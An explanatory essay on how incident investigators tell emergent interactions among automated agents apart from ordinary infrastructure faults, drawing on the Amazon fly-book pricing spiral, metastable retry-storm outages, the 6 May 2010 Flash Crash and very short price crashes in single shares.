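# After an incident: telling the interaction of automated agents apart from ordinary infrastructure faults

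## The question investigators face

Incident investigators work out why a system failed, so that its operators can repair it and regulators or courts can decide who is responsible for the damage. Many of these systems now contain automated agents. An agent is a program (or a person) that observes its surroundings and acts on them by its own decision rule. Trading algorithms are agents, as are AI models that can use tools such as a web browser. When agents share a market, a power grid or a computer network, each one's actions become part of what the others observe.

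Investigators of such a failure have to consider two kinds of explanation. In an emergent interaction, agents react to one another and produce an outcome that none of them would have produced alone. An infrastructure artifact is an outcome caused by a specific rule, bug, setting or measurement method in the system where the agents act. Attribution, the finding that a given cause produced a given incident, matters because it affects whether someone can be held responsible for a fix. A wrong setting has an owner, who can often correct it the same day. After an interaction, every operator may be able to show that their own agent worked as designed, which is one reason why the causes of the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010 stayed in dispute for years.

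Investigators have no standard method for telling the interaction of automated agents apart from an ordinary infrastructure fault. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of computer models that run alongside a physical system and help to control it, lists attributing emergent behaviour as an open research question. Attribution is difficult because every component may be working within the range its engineers validated it for. An investigator then finds no strange input or broken part, only feedback running through the whole system.

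### What researchers mean by "emergent"

Engineers mostly use "emergent" as Mogul does in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, for behaviour that is hard to predict from the behaviour of a system's components. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use a stricter definition in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, under which nobody should be able to deduce or explain the behaviour from the single components, because it arises through their interaction. *Looking Forward* (2025), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, defines emergent behaviour as what no single agent intended or foresaw.

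These definitions do not cover the same incidents. A failure can be hard to predict but easy to explain once someone has read the logs. Rushby argues in *On Emergent Misbehavior* that qualities are emergent only until somebody learns how to explain them. A traffic jam, for example, looks emergent until one adds to the model the rule that a fast car in heavy traffic cannot overtake a slow one and has to brake. He asks of system failures, "Emergent or just unexpected?" and answers that they are probably just unexpected, though he allows that in complicated settings it may help to treat them as a separate kind. By contrast, the classification that Darius and colleagues adopt is too broad for an investigator's purposes. It counts ordinary technical faults as a simple form of emergence, so calling an incident emergent does not help an investigator tell agent interaction from an ordinary fault.

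Language models complicate the question further, because AI agents that settle on a shared norm in a simulation may have worked it out between them, or each may have retrieved it from its training data. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the line between the two thin, and leave open how far the prompts and surrounding code shape behaviour that looks spontaneous.

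For investigations, it is safer to define emergent interaction by its mechanism, as above. An investigator can check records to see whether agents reacted to one another and whether the outcome depended on those reactions. This definition does not require anyone to have been surprised, so the finding still stands after someone has explained the incident.

### Two booksellers and a book about flies

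A small case from 2011 contains nearly every part of the problem, and its arithmetic is easy to follow. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how a researcher in his biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 textbook. The site listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies were listed at nearly $2.8 million. Eisen watched the page and posted his account on 22 April 2011, according to *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011).

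Once a day, the price from one seller, profnath, moved to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to undercut the competition slightly. He thought bordeebook probably had no copy and needed a margin to buy the book elsewhere if an order came in, and that its far greater number of customer ratings might attract buyers at the higher price. Either policy makes some commercial sense if the other seller's price stays fixed.

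The price rose by about 27% each round. If bordeebook's price at the start of a round is P, profnath moves to 0.9983 × P, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × P, or about 1.268 × P. After n rounds the price is P × 1.268ⁿ. A book that starts at $100 passes $23 million in about 52 rounds, a little over seven weeks at one round a day. The formula also fits the prices that Eisen wrote down. Early in his watch, bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds bring it within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak reached on 18 April. The two multipliers are enough to explain the climb.

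This is an emergent interaction by the definition above, because each program settles on a price when its rival's price is fixed. If the rival stays at $100, profnath's program stops at $99.83 and bordeebook's stops at $127.06. But the incident can also be explained as an infrastructure fault, because there was no limit on prices. Eisen pointed out that neither program had a "sanity check" on the prices it produced, and Amazon's site displayed a price of more than $23 million for a textbook.

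The usual way to decide between candidate causes is the but-for test, which asks whether the incident would have happened if one factor had been absent. Applied to the booksellers, starting from $100, it gives these results:

| Change | What the prices do |
|---|---|
| A fixed price replaces profnath's program | bordeebook's price settles 27% above it |
| A fixed price replaces bordeebook's program | profnath's price settles just below it |
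| bordeebook's multiplier is 1.001 | Each round multiplies the price by 0.9993, so it drifts slowly down |
| The site refuses prices above $1,000 | The climb ends after about ten rounds |

Any one of these changes would have prevented the book's $23 million price, so the but-for test does not identify a single culprit. It is good at ruling factors out. Neither program reacted to the fifteen used copies, for example, so the spiral would have run the same way without them. The remaining factors were all necessary, and the test does not rank them. To single one out, an investigator needs another standard, such as who had a duty to prevent the outcome or who could have prevented it most cheaply, or a more formal test of causation.

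The case also includes a natural experiment that tests the explanation. In a natural experiment, an unplanned interruption or difference changes one factor while the rest of the system carries on, so investigators can learn what that factor did by comparing events before and after the change, or with and without it. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. If bordeebook's program had simply been raising its price every day, it would have continued to do so, so the drop is good evidence that the program took its price from profnath's listing. The drop is weaker evidence about profnath's program, because somebody seems to have intervened there. Eisen never saw either program's code and inferred the two rules from the prices, which fit them to several digits.

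### Trigger, spread and sustaining loop

Eisen's account does not cover how the climb began, which did not matter for his purposes because any starting price would have led to the same spiral. In most incidents, people notice the start first, and it can distract them from what follows. It helps to separate three stages. The trigger is the event that starts the incident. Spread carries the disturbance from where it began to other parts of the system. A sustaining loop is feedback that keeps the failure going after the trigger is gone.

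*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with all three. A database can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache in front of it, a fast store of recent answers that handles 90% of requests, the service can take 3,000. Then the cache fails, which is the trigger. The trouble spreads to the database, which now receives far more requests than it can handle. It becomes so slow that requests time out before the answers come back, and late answers never enter the cache. Even if the cache servers are working again, the cache stays empty and the database stays overloaded.

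Three competent investigators could attribute this outage to three different causes: the fault in the cache, the decision to run a service at ten times the load its database could handle, and the time-outs that kept the cache from refilling. These explanations are compatible because each covers a different stage of the outage.

Nathan Bronson and colleagues introduced the framework in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), where a metastable failure is one that persists after its trigger has gone. They call the loop that sustains the failure the root cause, because many triggers can lead to the same failed state and fixing the loop protects against all of them. Brooker (2021) quotes this passage and calls it uncontroversial. Their argument is about prevention, and a court that wants to know who cut the power cable may reasonably care more about the trigger.

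Huang and colleagues then searched hundreds of public incident reports for the pattern and studied 22 cases from 11 organisations. Around 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors or latent bugs, such as a faulty configuration change, and around 35% of incidents involved a sudden spike in load. Nearly half had more than one trigger. The loops that sustained the outages varied much less. In more than half of the cases, programs kept the outage going by repeating their failed requests. The percentages are rough because published reports often give little detail and the researchers had to rely on their own judgment in some cases. The cases still show how an outage can begin as a plain infrastructure fault and continue as an interaction between programs.

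### How rules shape reactions

Repeated requests also show why the two explanations often combine. A client program that gets no answer from a server in time sends its request again. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a server that can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. Something slows it for a moment, every client retries, and the load rises to 560. After the original problem ends, the load is still above what the server can handle, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying, which engineers call a retry storm.

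A client that retries and a server that answers whatever arrives each follow a sensible rule, but together they can cause an overload that lasts. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to cycles among components that are each stabilising in isolation, where one component's effort to steady itself unsettles the next. In the paper's simulation, a server could handle 35 requests per time step against a normal load of 30. It recovered from one surge in demand, but another left a backlog that kept growing after demand had returned to normal. The failure disappeared when clients waited progressively longer between retries. Having the server handle original requests before retries could also remove it, with less delay for users. Each remedy changes one rule and leaves the same programs interacting, so whether their interaction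 can cause the failure depends on how they are configured.

However, a loop in a diagram does not by itself prove an interaction. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and simpler model, in which a server clears three requests a round and clients start to retry once more than four requests are waiting, with at most three retries a round. The queue empties after a burst of eight requests, but after a burst of ten it never does, even if clients send nothing new, because retries add three requests a round, as many as the server clears. The researchers prove that a lasting failure in their model requires a feedback cycle, but they also show that a cycle is not enough. Without retries, the model is an ordinary queue, which still has a cycle because its length depends on its earlier length, yet it always empties. An investigator who blames a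 loop therefore has to show that it was strong enough to sustain itself at that day's loads.

### Two ways to be wrong

Investigators can mistake a faulty setting for an interaction between agents. The setting's owner then has no reason to check it, so it stays uncorrected, and money goes into restraining or retraining agents that were not the problem. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a case that could have led to a similar mistake, in a personal assistant that runs on language models. A logging bug saved a web error page into a cache where the model expected news. The model wrote a confident industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the system sent it to the user. Anyone who read only the output would have blamed the model for making things up. Wu traced this fabrication and three others to bad input from the surrounding system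 and concluded that the fix belonged in that system. All four failures occurred in one system, which Wu built, and Wu classified them without independent reviewers. A better model might also have reported the error page as an error, in which case the model passes the but-for test too, but improving the model would not have fixed the logging bug.

The opposite mistake is to treat an interaction between agents as a routine fault. Engineers then repair the trigger but leave the loop in place, so the next trigger restarts it. In the small-scale case of Bordeebook and profnath, someone who took the $23 million price for a typing error would correct it to $106.23 and leave both multipliers unchanged. Bordeebook's program would then set its price at $134.97, profnath's would set its price at $134.74, and the prices would start climbing again.

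In larger systems the repair itself can strengthen the loop. After a power loss in June 2014, storage servers in Amazon's SimpleDB database overloaded a central locking service with retries, then stopped retrying and stopped serving data. According to Huang and colleagues, the engineers concluded that stopping the retries had spoiled the recovery and decided that the servers must keep retrying, but unlimited retries feed retry storms. About a year later another Amazon database, DynamoDB, failed in a similar way, and its storage servers kept retrying, though Huang and colleagues do not show that the earlier decision led to this failure. The link is clearer at the music service Spotify. After an outage in April 2013, its engineers added extensive logging to the code that handled failed requests so they could understand the retries better. In the outage of 4 June, the extra logging made each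 retry use more resources, which produced more retries.

Routine faults are by far the more common of the two. Amazon researchers write in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025) that ordinary safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud, and that self-sustaining failures are rare. An investigator who always assumes a routine fault will therefore usually be right. But by Huang and colleagues' count, at least four of the fifteen major outages at Amazon's cloud service in a decade were self-sustaining failures.

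## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. At its lowest point the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, was down 1,010.14 points on the day, or about 9%, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). CME Group owns the Chicago exchange where the fall began.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, investigated the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their joint publications: preliminary findings from 18 May, a final report from 30 September and an advisory committee's recommendations from February 2011. The blame shifted several times during that first year and again in 2015, to a man who traded from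 London.

### The half hour

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* noted that press reports had identified the company as Waddell & Reed Financial. The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went through.

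The E-mini fell 5.1% in the next 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in 23 minutes, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues calculated in *The Flash Crash* (2010). Most of the times below come from the regulators' September report, which their paper quotes at length. The timing of the two steep falls comes from the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), and the Accenture price from *“Flash Crash” on May 6, 2010* (2011), an article in the *Review of Futures Markets*.

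| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's algorithm starts to sell |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls 3% |
| 2:45 | The E-mini falls another 1.7% in 15 seconds |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's Stop Logic halts E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, trade at $0.01 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

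The first buyers of the fund's contracts included high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and resell very quickly and hold little, and arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and at the same time sold either the shares in the index or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks it. Their trades spread the selling from the Chicago futures market to the stock market.

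The high-frequency firms soon resold what they had bought, often to one another. According to the September report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 but added only about 200 to their holdings. Other buyers were disappearing, and by 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting on the exchange came to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The last 12.75 points of the fall, a little over 1%, took about half a second, according to Duffy's (2010) Senate committee testimony for CME Group.

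Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard, then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The futures recovered afterwards, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

### A typing error, then high-frequency traders

The first suspected cause was a "fat finger" error, in which somebody types an order far larger than intended. Compliance Week reported that the regulators' staffs, in their preliminary report, had found no evidence of such an error, or of hacking or terrorism, and were pursuing six working hypotheses. A typing error in a single share also fits the timing poorly, because Procter & Gamble, one of the shares that fell furthest, reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15, almost two minutes after the futures had hit bottom.

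The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) warned that further data might substantially alter the staffs' findings, and it did. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the staffs had already noticed a firm that sold E-minis but bought none between 2:32 and 2:51. In May they treated its sales as hedging, but by September they considered the same sales the trigger of the crash.

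In the meantime, public suspicion fell on high-frequency traders. More than 80% of American retail financial advisers in a June 2010 survey named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributors to the day's volatility. Kirilenko and colleagues were in a good position to check this, because they had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and had records that outsiders lacked. For each E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May they could see which accounts bought and sold, and which side's order had been waiting in the order book, the exchange's list of offers to buy and sell. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their trading pattern:

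| Class | Which accounts belong to it |
|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | The 16 most active accounts among those that bought and sold all day and held little |
| Market Makers | The other accounts with this pattern, about 190 on a typical day |
| Fundamental Buyers and Sellers | Accounts whose net purchases or sales for the day were at least 15% of their trading |
| Small Traders | Accounts that traded fewer than ten contracts that day |
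| Opportunistic Traders | The rest, probably including many arbitrageurs |

The researchers chose the accounts in the first two classes by their trading on 3 to 5 May, so an account's behaviour in the crash could not affect its label. Kirilenko and colleagues report in the published version of the paper that the High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500. Neither group had nearly enough capacity to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts.

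The researchers then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price, and tested whether this relationship changed while the E-mini was falling. It changed for the Market Makers but stayed almost exactly as it had been on the previous three days for the High Frequency Traders.

In the 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". They found that these traders tend to take the last contracts on offer at a given price just before the price moves. On 3 to 5 May, the High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of all sales into waiting buy orders, but 55% of the last 100 contracts before the best buying price dropped. They behaved similarly on 6 May. In a calm market, this only moves the price a few milliseconds sooner. When buyers are scarce, it can speed up a fall and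 leave slower traders, including Market Makers, with losses. Shortly before the halt, the High Frequency Traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as the price fell much further.

The published version is more cautious and states that it draws no causal conclusions from comparing holdings with prices. This caution is justified because an agent can help to cause an emergent interaction without changing its behaviour. The two booksellers' programs followed the same rules throughout their price spiral. The finding is good evidence against the idea that high-frequency programs malfunctioned or switched strategy that afternoon, but it leaves open whether their ordinary strategy made the crash possible. The researchers had wanted to estimate what that strategy cost the Market Makers, but the CFTC closed academic access to the data after their first results came out.

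### The sale and the exchange's denial

The September report named the fund's sale as the trigger. The size of the sale supported this, since no other trader had changed position by as much in one day in the E-mini that year. The account-level data support it more strongly. Between 2:32 and the halt, the Fundamental Sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than the Fundamental Buyers bought, and the fund's algorithm sold about 35,000. Without the fund, these longer-term sellers and buyers would have been roughly in balance if everyone else had traded the same way. Some of the buyers may have come in only because prices were falling, so the comparison can't show exactly what would have happened without the fund, but no other single trader is known to have sold on that scale in those minutes.

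The report also described a loop between the algorithm and the high-frequency firms. The firms' rapid reselling increased trading volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. Because the algorithm sold 9% of volume, the extra selling would die out unless each contract it sold led to about eleven contracts of trading (1 ÷ 0.09), enough to make it sell one more. The burst of trading in 27,000 contracts suggests that the same contracts changed hands many times in the final seconds, but it is weak evidence that the loop was this strong for the whole thirteen minutes.

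CME Group rejected the finding the next day. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the fund's contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that the fund had sold more than half of them while the market was rising. During the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales. The company also called the hedge legitimate and said that other traders did not know the total size of the order.

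CME Group had an interest in this question because the regulators had traced the trigger to its exchange, but its figures agree with theirs. The fund's share of below 5% weakens the regulators' account less than it appears to, because the algorithm based its target on the previous minute's volume and so fell behind when trading sped up. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the earlier minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's. A share below 5% is therefore about what this algorithm would produce while others were rapidly increasing the volume. Other traders did make more than 95% of the sales in the worst minutes, although some of them were reselling contracts that had come from the fund. The fund's sale could have triggered the fall in price even if other selling kept it going.

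The market data company Nanex raised a different objection, arguing that the fund's algorithm only posted offers and waited for buyers, and never submitted orders that would trade immediately at the best available price. Waiting for buyers puts much less pressure on the price. But as Kirilenko and colleagues note in their review of the research, Menkveld and Yueshen studied the fund's trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately.

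### Broken links between markets, and a disputed warning sign

In their paper, subtitled *A cautionary tale about highly fragmented markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen argue that arbitrage between the E-mini and the stock market may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. Investors can trade the companies in the S&P 500 through the E-mini in Chicago, through SPY or share by share, and the last two trade on many exchanges. Arbitrageurs normally keep the prices together. When the E-mini gets cheap compared with SPY, they buy it and sell SPY, so a seller in Chicago is in effect also selling to buyers in the stock market. If this link did break, the seller would have had to find buyers in Chicago alone, even if others elsewhere were willing to pay more.

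The account-level data fit this explanation fairly well. Opportunistic Traders took up most of the imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers, and Kirilenko and colleagues think many of them did so as arbitrageurs. If these traders lost confidence that they could sell in the stock market what they were buying in Chicago, the E-mini would lose its largest group of buyers. The crash would then have depended on how the markets were connected as well as on who was trading. An investigator with records only from Chicago would see that buyers had left but not why.

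Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara looked for signs of trouble earlier in the day. Their measure, VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading), estimates how one-sided trading has become. It divides trading into n successive buckets, each with the same number of contracts V, and estimates how many contracts in each bucket came from eager buyers (B) and how many from eager sellers (S):

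VPIN = (|B₁ − S₁| + |B₂ − S₂| + … + |Bₙ − Sₙ|) ÷ (n × V)

The measure runs from 0 for evenly balanced trading to 1 for entirely one-sided trading. A bucket with 60% sales and 40% purchases counts as 0.2 in the average. One-sided trading is dangerous for market makers because it often means their counterparties know something they do not, and market makers may withdraw in response. Easley and colleagues found abnormal levels of the measure in the hours before the crash. If they are right, the market was already fragile when the fund began to sell, and whatever made it fragile contributed to the crash along with the sale.

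Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. In their reconstruction, the measure peaked after the crash, and its ability to predict later volatility came mostly from its mechanical link to trading volume. Easley and colleagues defended the measure in a reply. The dispute is hard to settle partly because the method estimates purchases and sales from price changes, so the result depends on how a researcher makes the estimate. An investigator should be wary of using a disputed measure to decide between causes, especially one its designers proposed with this crash in mind.

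### Navinder Sarao's orders

In April 2015 the CFTC charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis through his own company in London, with price manipulation and spoofing. Spoofing is placing orders that one intends to cancel, so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. About the crash, the CFTC's *Release Number 7156-15* (2015) alleges only that he "contributed to" the market conditions that led to it.

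Sarao used a program to place between four and six very large sell orders at successive prices, at least three price steps above the best offer. Whenever the market moved, the program moved the orders too, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. On the twelve days that the CFTC examined, the orders averaged 504 contracts, against seven for other traders, and he cancelled more than 99% of them without a trade. Many trading programs check the order book for signs that sellers outnumber buyers, and his orders would have indicated to those programs that the price was about to fall.

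On 6 May he ran the program continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 New York time. It kept sell orders for 3,000 contracts, later 3,600, in the order book. These made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the last two hours of that period, and by 2:40 they nearly equalled all the waiting buy orders combined. Between 1:33 and 2:45 he also entered 135 smaller sell orders by hand and cancelled all but three of them before any trade.

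The main weakness in the case against Sarao is the timing. He cancelled the large orders at 2:40, and the steep fall started at 2:41. On other days, according to the CFTC, the price usually rebounded when he switched the program off. This time it fell 3% by 2:44. The CFTC could reply that two hours of false selling pressure had already driven buyers away, and that buyers do not return as soon as the pressure stops. The orders he entered by hand may also have mattered, but the complaint does not give the number he entered in the last four minutes.

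Sarao used the program on at least 442 days between 2010 and 2014. On 4 May 2010, two days before the crash, he switched it on 31 times and ran it for a total of three hours and 20 minutes, compared with over four hours and 25 minutes on 6 May. The market did not crash on 4 May, so his orders alone were not enough to cause a crash. Whether the crash would have happened without them is harder to establish, because there is no otherwise identical day without his orders to compare with 6 May.

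The case also showed that investigators can clear or blame only the agents whose actions they have records of. Kirilenko and colleagues had only records of completed trades for their earlier analysis, so they could not have detected the effect of orders that Sarao cancelled, however large it was.

In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016) announced a proposed settlement in which he admitted the allegations in its complaint. His plea is strong evidence that he placed orders he meant to cancel, but much weaker evidence that they caused the crash, because the settlement meant that no court had to hear experts argue over how much the orders had moved the price. When the charges came out, CME Group (2015) offered to review any new information but repeated that the futures market did not cause the crash. It added that the regulators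 had reached the same conclusion, which is a generous reading because their report found that the trigger was on CME Group's own exchange.

### How shares came to trade at a cent

The collapse of individual shares needs a separate explanation, because much of it happened after the futures had started to recover. Ordinary market rules were part of the cause. Market makers in shares always had to offer both to buy and to sell. A firm that did not want to trade could meet this duty with a "stub quote", a placeholder it did not expect anyone to use, such as an offer to buy at one cent. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a chosen level. Once the genuine buyers had gone, these orders could sell shares at the placeholder prices. In that sense, the sale of an Accenture share for one cent was an infrastructure artifact, although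 the quoting rule did no harm until the buyers withdrew.

The New York Stock Exchange also switched a share to slower trading when its price moved too far too quickly, while other exchanges continued at full speed. Orders could then go to venues with even fewer buyers. The times in *“Flash Crash” on May 6, 2010* support this as an explanation for the falls in some shares but not others. New York slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, and the one-cent trade came 104 seconds later. Procter & Gamble also reached its low after New York had slowed it. But 3M reached its low of $67.98 almost five minutes before New York slowed it, so the rule cannot have caused that fall.

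A similar problem affected the links between exchanges. Under the SEC's Rule 611, an exchange may not carry out an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying, with exceptions such as intermarket sweep orders. Another exception, "self-help", lets an exchange ignore a rival that is responding too slowly, and Nasdaq used it against NYSE Arca that afternoon. Self-help protects the exchange that uses it but also cuts it off from the rival's buyers. Consistent with this, Madhavan's study of exchange-traded funds (summarised by Kirilenko and colleagues) found that the funds that traded at stub-quote prices had their trading spread over unusually many venues.

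Some price data also arrived late. Traders whose feeds disagreed could not tell whether the falls were real, and many stopped trading until they could. The September report concluded that the delays were not the main cause of the crash but that uncertainty about the data influenced what traders did. Because an infrastructure fault changed how agents behaved, it is difficult to attribute the result to the fault or to the agents' interaction alone.

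Regulators changed several of the rules within months, long before anyone had settled what caused the E-mini to fall. In June 2010 the SEC and the exchanges began a pilot that paused trading in a share on every exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Later that year the SEC banned stub quotes and required market makers to keep their offers within a set distance of the best national price. Starting in 2013, the five-minute pauses were replaced by price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price. Rule 611 stayed in force, but in 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind it.

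### The five-second halt as a natural experiment

Stop Logic was designed to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, in which each sale lowers the price and triggers the next. It took effect when such a chain was about to push the E-mini outside the exchange's permitted range of six index points in either direction. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing traded. The exchange then held an auction to set a single opening price for the waiting orders, as it did at the start of each trading day, and resumed normal trading.

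The halt is informative because so much else stayed the same. The fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell at 2:45:28, and it sold them by about 2:51. It had sold about 2,600 contracts a minute before the halt, and it sold at more than twice that rate afterwards because volume was high and the algorithm still followed volume. Yet the price rose. If the fund's selling had been enough by itself to push the price down, the second half of the sale should have pushed it down more than the first. There is also no sign that the outlook for American companies improved during the five-second halt.

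The halt most likely worked because the missing buyers returned. In the last seconds before it, anyone who offered to buy risked losing money to faster sellers, so holding back was sensible for each trader but made the shortage of buyers worse for all of them. During the pause, they could place buy orders without that risk. This pattern fits well with a feedback loop between falling prices and disappearing buyers, which would be an emergent interaction as defined earlier. The halt probably did not work by slowing down the fund, because five seconds is only a twelfth of the minute over which the fund's algorithm measured volume.

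Still, the halt changed several things at once. It gave traders time to think, stopped the fastest firms from trading ahead of the others and gathered all the orders into one auction. CME Group says the pause gave participants time to supply orders, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses because such pauses make traders coordinate when they return. Neither can separate the pause's effect from the auction's. Because the halt stopped all traders together, it also does not show which of them had been necessary to the loop.

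Another problem is that Stop Logic acts only after an extreme move. Prices that have just fallen very far because buyers are briefly absent often recover anyway, so some of the rise might have come without any halt. The individual shares offer a partial comparison, because trading in them did not pause on all exchanges at once and many kept falling for another minute or two. But they also had stub quotes and conflicting exchange rules, which the E-mini did not. Researchers have to use simulations to study the same market without the halt, and the results depend on the rules they give the simulated traders.

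## Very short price crashes and the volatility spike of August 2024

After the crash of May 2010, the market data company Nanex searched older trading records and found thousands of much smaller crashes. Each affected a single company's shares and ended before a person could have reacted. One group of researchers attributed these crashes to the collective behaviour of trading programs, while another attributed them mostly to an order type that American market rules allow.

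### 18,520 events under 1.5 seconds

Neil Johnson and colleagues, including Nanex's Eric Hunsader, presented the first explanation in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) and published it as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). They counted a crash when a share's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike met the same criteria in the upward direction. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, more than ten per trading day, in price records for many shares and exchanges from 2006 to 2011.

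Their main evidence is that the pattern in event sizes changes at about the speed of human reactions. The sizes of events that lasted a second or more followed a power law, a regular pattern in which larger events are rarer. Price moves over longer periods follow a power law too. The pattern broke down as the researchers included shorter events, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues inferred that only machines set prices on timescales shorter than human reactions, and that people also help to set them on longer ones.

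They explain the difference with a model of N agents that all watch the last m price moves, recorded only as up or down. Each agent holds a few strategies for turning that history into a decision to buy or sell, and uses whichever has done best recently. The model allows 2^(m+1) different strategies, so what matters is the number of strategies per agent:

η = 2^(m+1) ÷ N

Suppose there are 160 agents. If they look back nine moves, there are 1,024 strategies and agents rarely share one. If they look back only three, there are 16 strategies, with an average of ten agents on each. Agents that share a strategy buy and sell together without agreeing to. Doubling the number of agents roughly doubles the price swings when η is well below 1, but raises them by only about 40% when η is above 1. The researchers argue that very fast programs have to be simple and therefore look at little history, which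 puts them in the crowded range.

A crash in the model can also sustain itself. If the strategies that have done best after three falls in a row mostly call for selling, the price falls again. The recent history is then still three falls, so the same agents sell again. *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release, quotes Johnson calling such a crowd a "cyber mob".

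This would be an emergent interaction, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers had prices but no record of who traded or what kinds of orders they used. A model that reproduces the price pattern shows that crowding could have caused the events, but other mechanisms might produce the same pattern. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between explanations may require data on the identity of trades and how each exchange handled them.

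### How one order can empty an order book

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, had some of that data. Their records showed which exchange carried out each trade and whether it came from an intermarket sweep order. They examined 5,140 events from September to November 2008 and May 2010, using the same Nanex definition as Johnson.

An exchange that receives a sweep order executes it at once against the orders on its own book, without looking for better prices elsewhere. Rule 611 normally bans trades at prices worse than those displayed on other exchanges, so the trader must at the same moment send further sweep orders to the exchanges displaying the best prices, each large enough to take all the shares displayed at that price. The rule protects only the best price on each exchange, so the trader doesn't have to fill the lower bids there.

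Suppose two exchanges hold these orders to buy a share:

| Price | Shares wanted on exchange A | Shares wanted on exchange B |
|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 100 | 100 |
| $49.99 | none | 1,000 |
| $49.80 | 100 | none |
| $49.50 | 100 | none |

A trader who wants to sell 400 shares quickly can then empty A's book:

1. The trader sends A a sweep order for 300 shares at $49.50 or better, and sends B one for 100 shares.
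2. B's order trades at $50.00, which satisfies Rule 611.
3. A sells 100 shares at $50.00, 100 at $49.80 and 100 at $49.50, and then has no buyers left.

The price on A has dropped 1%, although buyers on B still wanted 1,000 shares at $49.99. No program has reacted to another. To meet Nanex's definition, a drop would need to pass through more price levels, but the mechanism is the same. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell $1.89, or 1.6%, on the New York Stock Exchange in under 400 milliseconds and recovered immediately. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 carried the sweep marker.

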